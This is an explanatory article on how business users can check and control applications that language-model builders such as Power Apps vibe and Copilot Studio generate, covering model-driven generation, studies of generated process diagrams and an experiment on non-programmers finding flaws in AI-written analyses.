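# Human control of business applications that non-programmers generate with language models

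## How a non-programmer builds a business application with a language model

A no-code builder is a product that produces a working application without its author writing code. Companies have used such products for years, mostly for small systems that an IT department never gets round to building, such as equipment lists, onboarding checklists and project trackers. Since about 2025, many of these products have started from a written description. A business analyst types a few sentences about what the application should do, and a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text that can write both prose and code) writes the program. Within minutes, an application with forms, buttons and records appears on the screen. In *Build business apps with Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio*, which announced Microsoft's latest builders, Cunningham (2026), the vice president in charge of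 them, wrote that people "who could never write code" can now build applications this way. Cunningham added that generating the application is only part of the work, since it also has to connect to company data, run securely and fit the way people already do their jobs.

The author is the person who describes the application for a language model to build, typically an employee who knows the business process well and does not program. Microsoft calls this person a "maker" in its documents. Vibe coding means generating software by prompting a language model and judging the result mainly by running it, with little or no reading of the code. Professional programmers do it too, but unlike the author, they can read the code when they suspect a problem.

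Earlier no-code builders worked by drag and drop. The author picked a form or a list from a menu, placed it on the page, chose the table it should show, and typed any conditions into a box. This was slow, and the author could use only what the menu offered. Microsoft, explaining why its Power Apps product line now generates pages directly as code, concedes that the older approach restricted what people could customise. The older approach did make control easier, because the author had entered every rule in the finished application and knew which box it was in. When a language model generates the application from a one-paragraph description, the author makes only the decisions that the paragraph mentions, and the model makes the many others that the program needs. The finished screens do not show which decisions were the author's and which were the model's.

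### An illustrative application: expense claims

Take an invented example, an application for expense claims. The author, an analyst in the finance department, wants four things from it:

- Employees submit claims.
- A manager approves each claim.
- Claims above €1,000 need a second approval from finance.
- Employees see only their own claims.

An author could paste these four sentences into a builder. They leave much undecided, although they look complete. Does the €1,000 apply to a whole claim or to a single receipt, and with or without tax? What about a hotel bill in dollars? May a manager approve their own claim? If an employee changes the amount after the manager has approved it, does the approval still count? The last requirement cannot be true as written, because managers are employees too and have to see other people's claims to approve them. A colleague asked to build this by hand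 would probably ask some of these questions. A language model may ask them too, or it may pick answers without asking.

Behind its screens, the illustrative application has a data model and an access rule. A data model consists of the tables an application stores, their fields and the links between them. Here, one table would hold claims, each with an amount, a date and a status, and another would hold employees. Each claim would link to the person who submitted it, and each employee to a manager. An access rule sets which records each user may read or change, and it is enforced where the data is stored. The fourth requirement calls for such a rule. A screen that merely leaves out other people's claims would look the same to the author, but it is not an access rule, because anyone who can reach the data by another route can still access those claims.

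All of this stays harmless until the application goes into production, meaning that there is a live version with real users and real data.

### Power Apps vibe, from prompt to publication

Microsoft's Power Apps vibe illustrates the process well because its documentation covers each stage and it showed the author more than most builders do. Niiranen (2026), in *From preview to preview*, dates its launch to 18 November 2025 and recalls that the Power Apps site prompted every visitor to try it, even in regions where it did not yet work. The product never left preview, the stage at which Microsoft releases a feature early to collect feedback, and Microsoft announced its retirement on 12 October 2026. Under the timetable in Microsoft's *Migrate apps created from Power Apps Vibe* (2026), editing stopped after 30 November, authors can still migrate or download their applications until 31 December,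 and after that they lose access.

According to Microsoft's *Overview of the new Power Apps vibe experience (preview)*, the tool was intended for business analysts, "citizen developers" (employees who build software outside the IT department) and professional developers. The user began by typing or dictating a description. An optional button, "Enhance prompt", added detail to it, so the software could have written part of the specification before the user saw any result. Administrators, rather than users, decided whether to switch on models from Anthropic, another AI company, which Microsoft recommended "for higher quality apps", so two analysts at different companies could type the same words and receive programs from different models.

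The next stage produced a plan, a generated plain-language statement of users, requirements and features that the author may approve before the application is built. Microsoft's *Create apps, data, and plans together using vibe (preview)* describes a Plan mode that was on by default. In this mode, the agent, a language model that carries out a series of actions such as writing files, proposed a plan and sometimes asked follow-up questions. The author then selected "Accept this plan and create app". The author could also switch Plan mode off and go straight to building.

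What the author saw at this point was a readable document. What the author did not see was the list of questions that the agent had not asked. A plan for the illustrative expense application might state correctly that finance approves claims above €1,000 and contain nothing about foreign currencies. Accepting it leaves the currency question to the agent, whether or not the author ever thought of it. (Whether an accepted plan binds the code at all is a separate matter.)

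The agent then generated the screens, the code behind them and, if the application needed one, a data model. The author could open the data model in a separate view that showed the proposed tables, the links between them and some sample records. An analyst who is used to spreadsheets could probably judge the data model better than anything else the builder produced, because anyone who looks for a "currency" column can see if it is missing.

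Other decisions about the data were harder to notice. The builder did not automatically recommend a company's existing tables, which Microsoft lists as a limitation. Suppose the company in the expense example already keeps a list of staff and their managers in Dataverse, Microsoft's database service for business applications. Unless the author knew of that list and added it by hand, the illustrative application would get a new employee table filled with sample people and sample managers, and it would still run well in a demonstration. A menu item called "Row ownership" offered the options User, Team and Organization. Microsoft's instructions explain where to click to change it, but not what the change does. Dataverse can limit people to their own records only in tables whose rows belong to users or teams, so the fourth requirement of the expense example depends in part on a setting that its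 author had no evident reason to open.

All these tables were drafts held in memory. The first save stored the application, the table designs and the plan together, but the data stayed in the drafts until the author published them. Until then, the author could see a populated list of claims that did not exist in any company database.

A live preview was beside the data view. The author could click through the screens, switch between desktop, tablet and phone layouts, or press "Play" to run the application and scan a code to open it on a phone. Another view showed the application's source code file by file. The author could read this code but not change it, so it was of little use to a non-programmer.

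The author could change the application through chat or by editing it directly. In chat, the author could ask a question ("What does this button do?") or request a change, which the agent outlined and then made. With Plan mode on, the agent waited for the author to accept the outline before making the change. Plan mode switched off automatically once the edits were complete, so the agent made the next requested change without waiting unless the author turned the mode on again. In direct editing, the author could select an element on the screen and alter its text, font, colour or spacing without involving the agent, and could add or remove columns, rows and links in the data view.

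Authors could therefore change the look, the wording and the tables directly, but not the logic in the code. If the €1,000 limit in the expense example were in the code, the author could change it only by asking the agent.

The three parts of the solution were also connected. When the author modified the plan, the data or the application, the agent checked whether the other parts needed updating, updated them automatically, and summarised the changes in the chat. This spares the author a lot of tedious work, but the author learns of the changes only afterwards, in a summary. Suppose the author of the expense application splits the "amount" column into a net amount and a tax amount. The form has to change, and so does the comparison with €1,000, which must now use one of the two figures or their sum. The agent chooses which, and the author may not find out unless the summary mentions it.

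The author could publish the application in a few clicks. When the author pressed "Publish", the builder offered to publish any draft tables too, and these became real Dataverse tables in the same environment, a workspace with its own data and settings. The author could then share the application with named colleagues or security groups. Microsoft's instructions don't require a test between the preview and publishing. Microsoft tells authors to press "Publish" when they are ready to release the application "for production", but warns on the same page that preview features "aren't meant for production use".

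Documents like these are poor evidence of how often the generated application was right, because they come from the product's maker and describe how the product should behave. Microsoft's *FAQ for Power Apps vibe experience (preview)* acknowledges that a generated application may not fully reflect what its author intended, advises testing before publication, and leaves validation to the author. It says Microsoft's own evaluation includes functional testing before release, user studies, and usage data such as completion rates and the ratio of positive to negative feedback, but it gives no figures. Completion and satisfaction are also weak measures of correctness, because an author who doesn't notice that the second approval never triggers will finish the application and give positive feedback.

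### What replaced it

Microsoft now directs authors to two other builders. One is part of Copilot Cowork, an AI agent for office work, and the other is part of Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents and automated workflows. Microsoft's notice to administrators (2026) describes the same sequence as before: a first draft by conversation, then refinement, preview, testing, publication and sharing. By default, the author builds in a personal environment, isolated from the one colleagues share. Microsoft began rolling out a third option, Copilot Code, in October (Mangalam, 2026, *Microsoft has begun rolling out Copilot Code for building apps*). It also starts from a plain-language description.

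The service that hosts the finished applications left preview in November. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features* (2026), the service keeps the published version live while the author works on the next one, so the author can experiment with the expense application without disturbing colleagues who are submitting claims. The builder in Copilot Studio was still in preview on 12 November.

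Two early users published accounts of the new builders, and in both cases the software left something out or made a choice without telling the user. Quickenden (2026), in *Build Apps in Minutes with Copilot Cowork*, asked for an application that would display entries from a Microsoft product roadmap. Copilot restated the task, asked clarifying questions and built a first version in about ten minutes. That version had screens but no connection to the data feed, so Quickenden had to ask for the connection separately. Pasión por la tecnología's *Microsoft 365* (2026) notes that Copilot Studio can keep an application's data either in memory or in SharePoint lists, which are permanent tables on a company's intranet. Depending on the instructions, Copilot Studio may ask which to use, but in this case it did not.

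These are single attempts by people who write about Microsoft software for an audience, so they don't show how common such gaps are. Both writers caught the gaps knowing what to look for, whereas an analyst who has never had to think about where an application keeps its records would have little reason to notice that the question was missing.

People who built an application in Power Apps vibe also face the task this month of moving it to Copilot Studio. Microsoft offers a one-click migration that creates a new application from the old one's source code. They can instead download the code and attach it to a prompt, and an agent rebuilds the application from it. For both methods, Microsoft tells them to compare the new application with the original, check that it uses the company's real data rather than sample data, and keep the original until the new one works as expected. In an October version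 of these instructions, Microsoft explained that the agent might invent sample data if the prompt did not name the real tables, and that the manual method would not carry over unpublished draft tables. People who cannot read code therefore have a few weeks to confirm that two programs do the same thing. Copilot Studio charges for previewing and testing an application as well as for building it.

### Builders that show the author less

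In Lovable and Replit, two popular builders from outside Microsoft, the user types into a chat in one pane and watches the application change in another. Both products let users open the code, and Replit began as an online editor for programmers, but a newcomer can publish an application at a public web address without looking at any code. Power Apps vibe also played down the code, but it had separate views for the plan and the data model, so an author could inspect those as well as the screens. Where the conversation is the main record, the author can look up what they asked for, which may not match what the program does.

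In October 2025, Microsoft introduced App Builder, an agent inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. Microsoft promised in its launch announcement that App Builder would produce working applications in minutes with "no database setup required". App Builder could keep the records in Microsoft Lists, a simple table service, and makers shared an application by sending a link, as with a document. Microsoft (2026) states in its support instructions that makers cannot see or modify the generated code, or edit the columns of a list once App Builder has generated it. If a button does not work, the maker asks App Builder to fix it.

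The same instructions warn that anyone in the organisation with the link and access to Copilot can use the application "including all its data". That is convenient for a sign-up sheet, but it conflicts with the fourth requirement for the illustrative expense application, and an author who thought of sharing only in terms of documents could easily miss the conflict. App Builder was also due to close on 30 November, according to the October notice that Niiranen quotes.

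### What an author would need in order to be in control

These builders differ in what they let an author see and change, and those differences matter only to the extent that they help with four things. First, the author of the expense application has to know what the builder built: which tables exist, who may approve what, and which decisions the agent made without asking. Second, the author has to be able to tell whether the application is right. This is harder, because an application that never sends the €1,200 claim to finance can look identical to one that does, at least until someone submits such a claim and follows it through. Third, the author has to be able to remove a fault without breaking another part, although the only way to change the logic may be another request to the same agent. Fourth, because some faults will remain despite all this, the author or somebody else in the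 company has to be able to limit the harm, either by keeping a wrong application away from real claims and colleagues or by making sure that a failure does not show everyone's expenses to everyone.

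## Reviewing a model of the application instead of its code

An author who cannot read code may still be able to review a data model or a process model, which are shorter and determine what the code will do. A process model is a diagram or set of rules stating which steps may follow which, and under what conditions. Both models use the vocabulary of the business. A finance analyst who cannot read a JavaScript function still knows whether a claim may go from "submitted" to "paid" without approval.

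The idea is older than language models. Software engineers have generated programs from diagrams since the early 2000s, a practice called model-driven engineering. In *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026) say the practice peaked in the early 2010s and suspect that it declined because few people can draw a good model from a client's requirements. A language model can now draw a first version quickly, but the application's author still has to judge that version and needs some assurance that the finished program will follow it.

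### The expense-claim process as a table

In the example expense application, a claim is always in one of five states: Draft, Submitted, Awaiting finance, Approved or Rejected. A transition moves the claim from one state to another when a particular person takes a particular action. The whole process model fits in six rows.

| From | Who does what | Condition | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Employee submits | none | Submitted |
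| Submitted | Manager approves | Total of €1,000 or less | Approved |
| Submitted | Manager approves | Total above €1,000 | Awaiting finance |
| Submitted | Manager rejects | none | Rejected |
| Awaiting finance | Finance approves | none | Approved |
| Awaiting finance | Finance rejects | none | Rejected |

The author's four sentences left open whether the limit applies to each receipt or to the total of a claim. The table applies it to the total, and an author who meant something else can see that and object.

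Suppose the language model had swapped the two conditions, so that small claims go to finance and large ones need only the manager. The error in the code can be a single character, such as "<" instead of ">". In the table, it is a row that lets a manager alone approve a total above €1,000, which someone who wrote the requirement an hour ago will probably notice.

Suppose instead that an employee submits a claim for €900, the manager approves it, and the employee then changes the total to €1,400. The claim stays in the Approved state and finance never sees it. Every row in the process model's table is correct, but there is no row for changing an amount because that does not move a claim between states. The data model shows only that a claim has an amount. To catch the fault, the author would have to notice that an amount can change after approval, which is not in either document.

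Researchers measure these two kinds of fault separately. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) tests how well language models extract rules from text. It measures precision, the share of extracted rules that are correct, and recall, the share of correct rules that the model extracted. An author can check the table's precision by reading it row by row, but this reveals much less about recall because missing rules don't appear in the table.

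A grid helps a little. The author lists the five states down the side and the actions along the top, including those that almost any database table permits, such as editing and deleting. With submit, approve, reject, edit and delete, there are 25 cells, and the author must fill in each one, even if only with "not allowed". An empty cell where "Approved" meets "edit" is hard to overlook. But 25 cells is a lot for a small application, and the grid covers only the actions that somebody thought to list, so it would not show that an employee can split a €1,400 dinner into two claims of €700.

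### From an approved model to a program

In most of the new builders, a language model writes the code after the author approves the plan, as the agent in Power Apps vibe did. The approved plan is then part of the prompt. Approval does not guarantee that the language model will follow the plan, and an author who cannot read the code can check only by testing the application.

In template-based generation, fixed rules use the model to fill the gaps in a template, which is a piece of program text. For example, the rules produce a form for each table, and for each transition a button that appears only in the right state. The same model always gives the same program. The author still has to check the model, but the generator's makers can test the generator once for all their customers.

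Cabot (2025), in *Vibe Modeling*, proposes using a language model for the model and templates for the code. Vibe modeling, as Cabot defines it, means building software through conversation with a language model tuned for modeling instead of coding. It proceeds as follows:

1. The author describes the system to an agent and may add other material, such as interview notes or guidelines.
2. The agent proposes a model, which everyone should treat as uncertain.
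3. The author and the agent discuss and refine it. If the application is complex or critical and a modeling expert is available, the expert questions the author about gaps or corrects the model directly.
4. Once the model is good enough, templates produce the code and, where needed, the database and the scripts that install the application.

Cabot claims two advantages over vibe coding. The first is that people without coding expertise can validate a model with limited effort, whereas with code they can only trust the language model blindly. The second is that nobody needs to recheck the code each time the templates regenerate it. The second claim follows from how templates work, provided the templates are sound, but Cabot offers no trial of the first. In the same paper, Cabot discusses a set-up in which several agents compete to propose models, and remarks that leaving the choice to the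 user may not be feasible if the user lacks the technical expertise to judge the proposals. This is a reason to doubt the first claim, because someone who cannot tell which of two models is right is in a weak position to approve one of them.

Calamo and colleagues provide some evidence on how far a program can differ from its model when a language model writes the code. They took eight business cases, each with a carefully checked model, that instructors had used and refined in teaching for more than ten years. An older template-based generator, the Merlin Prototyper, turns such models into Java programs that always pass the tests the tool derives from the same model. The researchers then had AI agents write modern web applications for the eight cases.

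Agents working from the application models and the written case descriptions, mainly with the open language model Kimi K2.5, produced eight applications that together passed 1,050 of 1,090 tests (about 96%), but only three of them passed every test. In another run, the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the template-generated programs instead. The resulting applications passed 821 of 825 tests, though three of the eight failed at least one.

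Across all the runs, the weakest areas were the number of records that may be linked to one another and the order of state changes, where about 80% of tests passed. These failures matter more than the averages because an author would have approved both kinds of rule in the model. In the illustrative expense application, such a fault could give a claim two managers or let it skip the Awaiting finance state.

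The percentages are rough because an agent adapted the tests for each new application, so the number of tests differed between runs, and because no test covered the screens. The templates' perfect score is also less impressive because the same tool generated both the programs and the tests. Newer language models would probably do better than those of early 2026, but even with a high average, an author with one application has no way of knowing whether it is missing a transition.

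### Choosing a route by user and risk

*Vibe-driven model-based engineering* (Cabot, 2026) extends the proposal to cases where templates alone are not enough. A person or an agent draws a model of the application, and then either templates or a language model writes the code. A language model gets the application model in its prompt as a specification. People can inspect the application model before any code exists on every route, but only templates guarantee that the code will match it.

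A project can also switch methods partway, for example by generating a dependable core from templates and then letting a language model improve the appearance, which templates handle poorly. Cabot suggests giving the agent written instructions not to touch the generated core. The agent may not follow them, so they offer less protection than locking the files would.

The reverse order looks more promising for an author who does not program. A language model quickly writes a prototype, people in the business try it and correct the model of the application, and templates then generate the real application from the corrected model. Suppose the analyst in the expense example tries such a prototype and happens to edit an approved claim. The analyst can then notice the missing rule before its absence does any harm, and the quality of the prototype's code doesn't matter.

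Non-programmers with no modeling skills can leave the models to the agents and judge only explanations or prototypes, which Cabot calls indirect validation. This is convenient, but it brings back part of the original problem, because they are again approving something other than what they receive.

Cabot also wants tools to store a confidence score with each element that an agent proposes, and to record who proposed and approved each change. In the expense example, a low score next to "total above €1,000" would give the author a reason to check that condition first. Cabot leaves open how to obtain scores reliable enough for this.

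### How accurate the generated models are

The most obvious objection is that the application model may be wrong. Templates make this more serious because they reproduce the model's errors exactly.

In *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open language models on 105 written process descriptions, five times each. The models had to turn each description into a diagram in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard in which rectangles stand for tasks and diamonds for points where the path splits or joins. Software scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on whether it obeyed the notation's rules, how easy its structure should be to understand, and how closely its content resembled a reference diagram.

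Six of the language models produced too few valid files to be included. The other eleven scored above 0.8 on the notation's rules and on ease of understanding, but only between 0.53 and 0.58 on content. On nine further descriptions, five consultants with years of experience in process modeling drew their own diagrams and scored 0.52 on content, against 0.50 for the best language model. Diagrams evidently lose points for wording a task differently from the reference or using another level of detail, so a content score near 0.5 does not mean that half the rules in a diagram are wrong.

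Lauer and colleagues also found that the consultants' diagrams were of fairly even quality, while the same language model could produce very different diagrams from the same description on different runs. An author could use this variation by generating the diagram twice and checking where the two versions differ, although this would not catch a mistake that both versions share. The study did not test commercial language models or ask people to judge the generated diagrams. The newest language model it tested dates from April 2025, so today's builders probably do better.

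If a language model draws the process it knows from training instead of the one described, the error is harder for a reviewer to spot because the diagram looks sensible. *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kourani, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tested for this error. The study used four common business processes and two altered versions of each, one with the order of steps reversed and one with the step names shuffled. Ten language models drew diagrams from the written descriptions.

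The language models often changed the described process to resemble the normal one. Given the shuffled description of complaint handling, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a process with a similarity of 0.80 to ordinary complaint handling and 0.12 to the one described. Telling the language models to disregard their background knowledge helped in some cases. For OpenAI's o3, average similarity to the shuffled processes rose from 0.25 to 0.53. But the same instruction lowered Kimi K2's score on the reversed processes from 0.53 to 0.32.

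Few companies have processes as strange as these, and the language models are from 2024 and 2025, but a similar error could occur in the expense example. Suppose this company, unusually, has finance check the receipts before the manager sees the claim. A language model might draw the usual order instead, and a reviewer would notice the mistake only if they had this company's rule in mind, because the diagram would match how expense claims normally work.

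The problem grows with the size of the workflow. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a customer-service platform whose rules for directing calls and chats combine up to 15 conditional branches. One wrong value or dropped branch changes what the workflow does. Language models that do not reason at length before answering were good at reading such rules but comparatively poor at writing them out as a dense structure in one pass. A person reviews each workflow before the platform uses it.

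One reply to the objection is to have another language model check the diagram. Kumar, Zhao and Dobariya (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Process Model Analysis and Optimization*, planted errors in a diagram of a mortgage application. One version sent every application down both the approval path and the rejection path at once. OpenAI's o3 found the planted errors and suggested repairs. Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed notation errors and reported some that did not exist. Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 also missed the logical errors.

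Newer language models would presumably raise fewer false alarms. But anyone familiar with diagrams and mortgages could recognise the planted errors. If the diagram in the expense example wrongly set the limit at €10,000, it would still be logical, and a checker could detect the error only if somebody had also given it the company's expense policy.

### Questioning the steps behind a diagram

An author who is given a finished diagram has to approve everything at once. In *Pragmos*, Hernández-Ávalos and García-Bañuelos (2026) describe a prototype that breaks the work into steps and shows the analyst the result of each. They contrast it with ProMoAI, an earlier tool that gives the analyst the finished diagram but hides the technical representation behind it.

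Pragmos first asks a language model for all the execution paths that a description implies. An execution path is simply a list of activities in the order in which they happen. For the illustrative expense application there would be four:

- submit, manager approves
- submit, manager rejects
- submit, manager approves, finance approves
- submit, manager approves, finance rejects

Nobody needs training to read these paths. The software uses them to work out which activities precede others and which exclude each other. It then asks the language model which activities can happen at the same time, and then which can repeat. Established algorithms assemble the answers into a BPMN diagram without using a language model.

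The paths also help check the diagram. One test description covered an online exam that students retake if they score below 60%. The first version of the diagram made every student retake the exam at least once, even those who had passed. Comparing the diagram with the original paths exposes the mistake, because one path contains no retake. The software can then correct the loop.

For the expense claim, a list of paths would help an analyst notice some omissions. Two of the four paths end in a rejection, and an analyst reading them might well ask whether the employee may correct the claim and submit it again. The six-row table has the same gap, but it is easier to miss there. The list would not help with the approved claim whose amount changes from €900 to €1,400, because the author's description never mentions changing an amount, so no path would include that change.

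Hernández-Ávalos and García-Bañuelos ran Pragmos on 45 process descriptions from a public collection and checked the resulting diagrams themselves. They judged the logic correct except where the descriptions were very long. They have not yet studied whether analysts find the steps useful.

### Rules instead of routes

In a Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graph, any activity may happen at any time unless a rule prevents it, whereas a flowchart permits only the routes it shows. Software can run the process directly from the graph's rules.

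Abbad-Andaloussi, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Conceptual Models via Abstract Notation Engineering*, explain the five basic kinds of rule. In the illustrative expense application, they could look like this:

- **Condition:** finance cannot approve a claim until the manager has approved it.
- **Response:** once an employee submits a claim, the manager's decision becomes an obligation.
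- **Milestone:** nobody can pay a claim while a required finance approval is outstanding.
- **Exclusion:** the manager's approval removes "change amount" from the available actions.
- **Inclusion:** a rejection makes "change amount" available again.

The exclusion rule closes the gap in the six-row table, but only if somebody thinks to include it. If a DCR graph lacks a prohibition, the application permits the action, and the author may never hear about it. A missing route in a flowchart is easier to discover, because somebody who needs it gets stuck and complains.

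When *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) appeared, the tools for generating such rules from text like the author's four sentences relied on early language models and captured only the most basic elements. They ignored data completely, so they could not have found any rule that depends on an amount. The author would have had to add the expense application's €1,000 limit by hand.

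The researchers plan to try modern language models, with a person checking the result, and to add explanations of why an activity is not possible at a given moment. Such explanations would suit an author, who might naturally ask, "Why can't finance approve this claim?" The researchers also report that the graphs become hard to follow beyond 20 to 30 activities, although grouping activities that share rules helps a little. A modest business application could reach that size.

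### Whether authors can read the models

The objection that affects non-programmers most directly is that they have to learn the notation. Cabot concedes that validating a model may require some basic modeling knowledge, and in the 2026 paper encourages everyone to acquire it.

No experiment in this line of research has yet shown how many faults business analysts find in a generated model. The consultants whom Lauer and colleagues recruited were the closest to business analysts, but they drew diagrams instead of reviewing generated ones. The developers of Pragmos checked its output themselves.

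*The Case for Vibe Modeling* (Chakraborty, Mittermaier and Michael, 2026) reports the only survey that asked people directly about vibe modeling. The survey received 17 responses from students in software engineering courses at two universities. The students read four hypothetical scenarios, which differed in whether the model came before or after the code and whether the system was new. They did not use a vibe modeling tool.

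Seven student volunteers rated how useful vibe modeling would be on a scale from 1 to 101. Six gave it more than 60 for understanding generated code, five gave it more than 50 for validating the code, and four gave it more than 50 for understanding changes. Chakraborty and colleagues present the last use as a particular strength, although it had the smallest majority. The ratings cannot show much either way, because so few students gave them and the question was optional.

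In the scenario closest to Cabot's proposal, a person reviews a generated model before fixed rules produce the code. The three most common reasons for distrusting this approach, each given by seven students, were that the language model might give misleading or invented information, that it might oversimplify, and that it would not communicate its uncertainty. The students were less concerned about relying too heavily on AI in this scenario than in the one that began with code. Reviewing a model therefore seemed to reassure them about the process, but they still had doubts about what the language model produced.

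That reassurance may be misleading, because an author who feels they understand a diagram may still be unable to predict what the application will do. Abbad-Andaloussi and colleagues redesigned the symbols of DCR graphs, replacing clusters of low-level rules with single signs for common patterns such as a fixed sequence. They tested the new symbols on 14 people who already knew DCR graphs. The participants preferred the redesigned diagrams and rated them as clearer, but they did not make significantly fewer mistakes when asked which sequences of steps a diagram permitted. In interviews, they found the individual symbols intuitive but had trouble working out how the surrounding rules affected those symbols. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

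Another answer to the objection is to avoid diagrams. Burattin, Grama and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Processing Textual Descriptions of Business Processes*, let people describe processes in fixed sentence patterns that software can translate into formal models. Users must learn which patterns are allowed, but that is probably easier than learning a set of arrows. The sentences they review are the specification itself, whereas a language model's free-form summary is another generated text that could be wrong.

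### Behaviour that does not fit the templates

Templates can produce only what their makers foresaw. Calamo and colleagues note that the programs from their template-based generator follow the tables, the links and the permitted state changes but contain none of the business logic. For the illustrative expense application, such a generator could ensure that finance approves only after the manager does. It probably could not send claims above €1,000 to finance and let smaller ones through. A richer set of templates could handle this simple comparison, but converting a hotel bill from dollars or reading the total from a photographed receipt would need something other than templates.

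Diagrams that a language model draws from text have a similar limit. *Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions* (2026) reports diagrams with branches and conditions that software can process, but without the details needed to carry out each task. A box labelled "notify finance" does not specify the address or the content of the message. The researchers intend to fill such boxes with generated code, which the application's author again could not read. *A Decomposed Hybrid Approach to Business Process and Data Modeling* (2026) partly addresses this by extracting the process and the data from the same description and combining them with fixed algorithms into one executable model. That would at least connect the "amount" in the €1,000 rule to a field.

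Cabot's reply is to let a language model write whatever the templates cannot, with the approved model as its guide. This is reasonable as long as the author knows which parts the templates produced and which the language model wrote. In the expense application, the author could rely on the approved table for the order of approvals if the templates produced that part. The currency conversion would need testing with real amounts, because approving the model does not show whether a language model wrote the calculation correctly.

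## Whether business users find errors in plain-language explanations

An author who doesn't want to learn a notation can ask the language model to explain in plain prose what it has built. Power Apps vibe answered questions such as "What does this button do?" in its chat, and the indirect validation that Cabot describes relies partly on such explanations. A finance analyst can read one without training, but it is harder to notice that a sentence is wrong or missing. Researchers have tested this mostly on generated data analyses, which business people now request in much the same way as applications.

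### Faults in the approach and faults in the code

Suppose the explanation of the example expense application reads: "When a manager approves a claim above €1,000, the claim goes to finance. The application converts other currencies at the rate on the day of approval." The analyst may object that company policy uses the rate on the day of the expense. This is a fault in the approach. The program does what the explanation describes, so the analyst can find the fault by reading the explanation.

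Suppose a stray zero makes the code compare the total with €10,000. The explanation still describes the rule the analyst wanted, so the analyst cannot find the error by reading it, however carefully.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, distinguish faults in the approach from faults in the code. In their example, a language model correctly explained the method it had chosen to predict sales, but its code called a function that does not exist. Virk and Liu conclude that non-programmers cannot catch such code faults and so need systems without them. Their study therefore tested only whether business people notice faults in the approach.

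### Ten professionals and eight analyses

Virk and Liu recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a university degree and used marketing data for decisions at least once a month, and none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. They all received the same table, with 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for a hypothetical TV company.

For each of eight tasks, Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from 2024, wrote code and revised it until it ran without crashing. The model then described its methods and results in prose. Virk and Liu compared each description with the code and corrected it where necessary. The participants saw only the prose.

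Every answer had at least one flaw that Virk and Liu had identified beforehand. Their examples show how varied these were:

| Task | Example of a flaw in the answer | What helps a reader notice it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add variables that help predict sales | No variable for the delayed effect of marketing | Technical and marketing knowledge |
| 2. Choose the best model for predicting sales | A measure of error that is hard to interpret | Technical knowledge or general reasoning |
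| 3. Adjust the drivers of sales to maximise sales | Adjusts competitors' online advertising, which is unrealistic | Marketing knowledge |
| 4. Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Technical knowledge or general reasoning |
| 5. Explain why weeks with similar marketing differ in sales | Mentions outside factors but names none, such as holidays | Technical and marketing knowledge |
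| 6. Find what drives growth over several weeks | Compares sales with the same week's factors, not earlier ones | Technical knowledge |
| 7. Explain sudden peaks in sales | No account of holidays | Marketing knowledge |
| 8. Estimate the effect of promotions and discounts | Assumes that each extra promotion helps as much as the last | Technical and marketing knowledge |

The study gave participants good reason to be suspicious. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. An analyst reading a summary between meetings would probably be less careful than they were.

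Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some of the flaws Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision. The examples for tasks 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 are in this category.

Lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. About 72% of the flaws that participants found involved data science, so they could follow at least some of the technical content. Yet all ten participants missed a flaw in task 3 that took no technical knowledge to spot. The language model had searched for the best level of advertising and other drivers only within the range that the company had already tried, although a company can spend more on advertising than it ever has. Most participants also did not object when the analysis of sales peaks in task 7 ignored the season, which people in marketing routinely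 consider.

Participants pointed out faulty logic more often than omissions. In task 1, nobody named the variables that the model should have added. Omissions would also be hard to spot in an explanation of the illustrative expense application, as they are in the six-row table, because the explanation would contain no sentence about a missing rule for the user to disagree with.

The comments suggest how people read the answers. A marketing associate approved of the general idea of comparing two models in task 2 and did not examine the steps. A chief marketing officer complained about the same answer, saying "we're just supposed to trust the results". The complaint was fair, because the answer gave the error as roughly 133,936,095, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. It did not give the square root, about 11,573, which a reader could at least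 have compared with sales in a normal week.

Some objections were wrong. A real estate manager wanted to set aside more data for testing the model than for training it, which would usually make the predictions worse. If an application's author acts on a mistaken objection, they ask the agent to change something that was right.

### The pricing flaw, shown in three ways

Task 4 was to find how much sales would increase if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. This requires predicting sales at many prices in that range and picking the highest result. The language model predicted sales only at $1,000. Noticing this flaw takes no knowledge of statistics, but only five of the ten participants reported it.

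Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlook decisions within a paragraph and accept a decision more easily if they can't think of another option. They recruited 18 more people by the same criteria and tested two new layouts. One divided the explanation into steps under headings. The other had the same steps and added two alternatives to each decision. Each participant judged four tasks in each layout, so nine people saw each version of a task.

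With separate steps, eight of nine people found the pricing flaw. When the alternatives were there too, only four of nine found it.

The headings probably helped because they put the single price where readers could easily compare it with the range in the question. The alternatives may have distracted readers. In Virk and Liu's printed example, from task 2, the alternatives to the chosen prediction methods are "gradient boosting regression" and "support vector regression", each with its advantages and drawbacks. A marketing manager can't judge which of these is better, and trying to do so takes time that could be spent looking for the simple mistake. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. People also found more flaws in tasks 2 and 8 when the alternatives were left out.

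In tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, however, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, even though the alternatives did not point directly to those flaws. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may have encouraged people to think more critically about the whole answer, but they call this early evidence.

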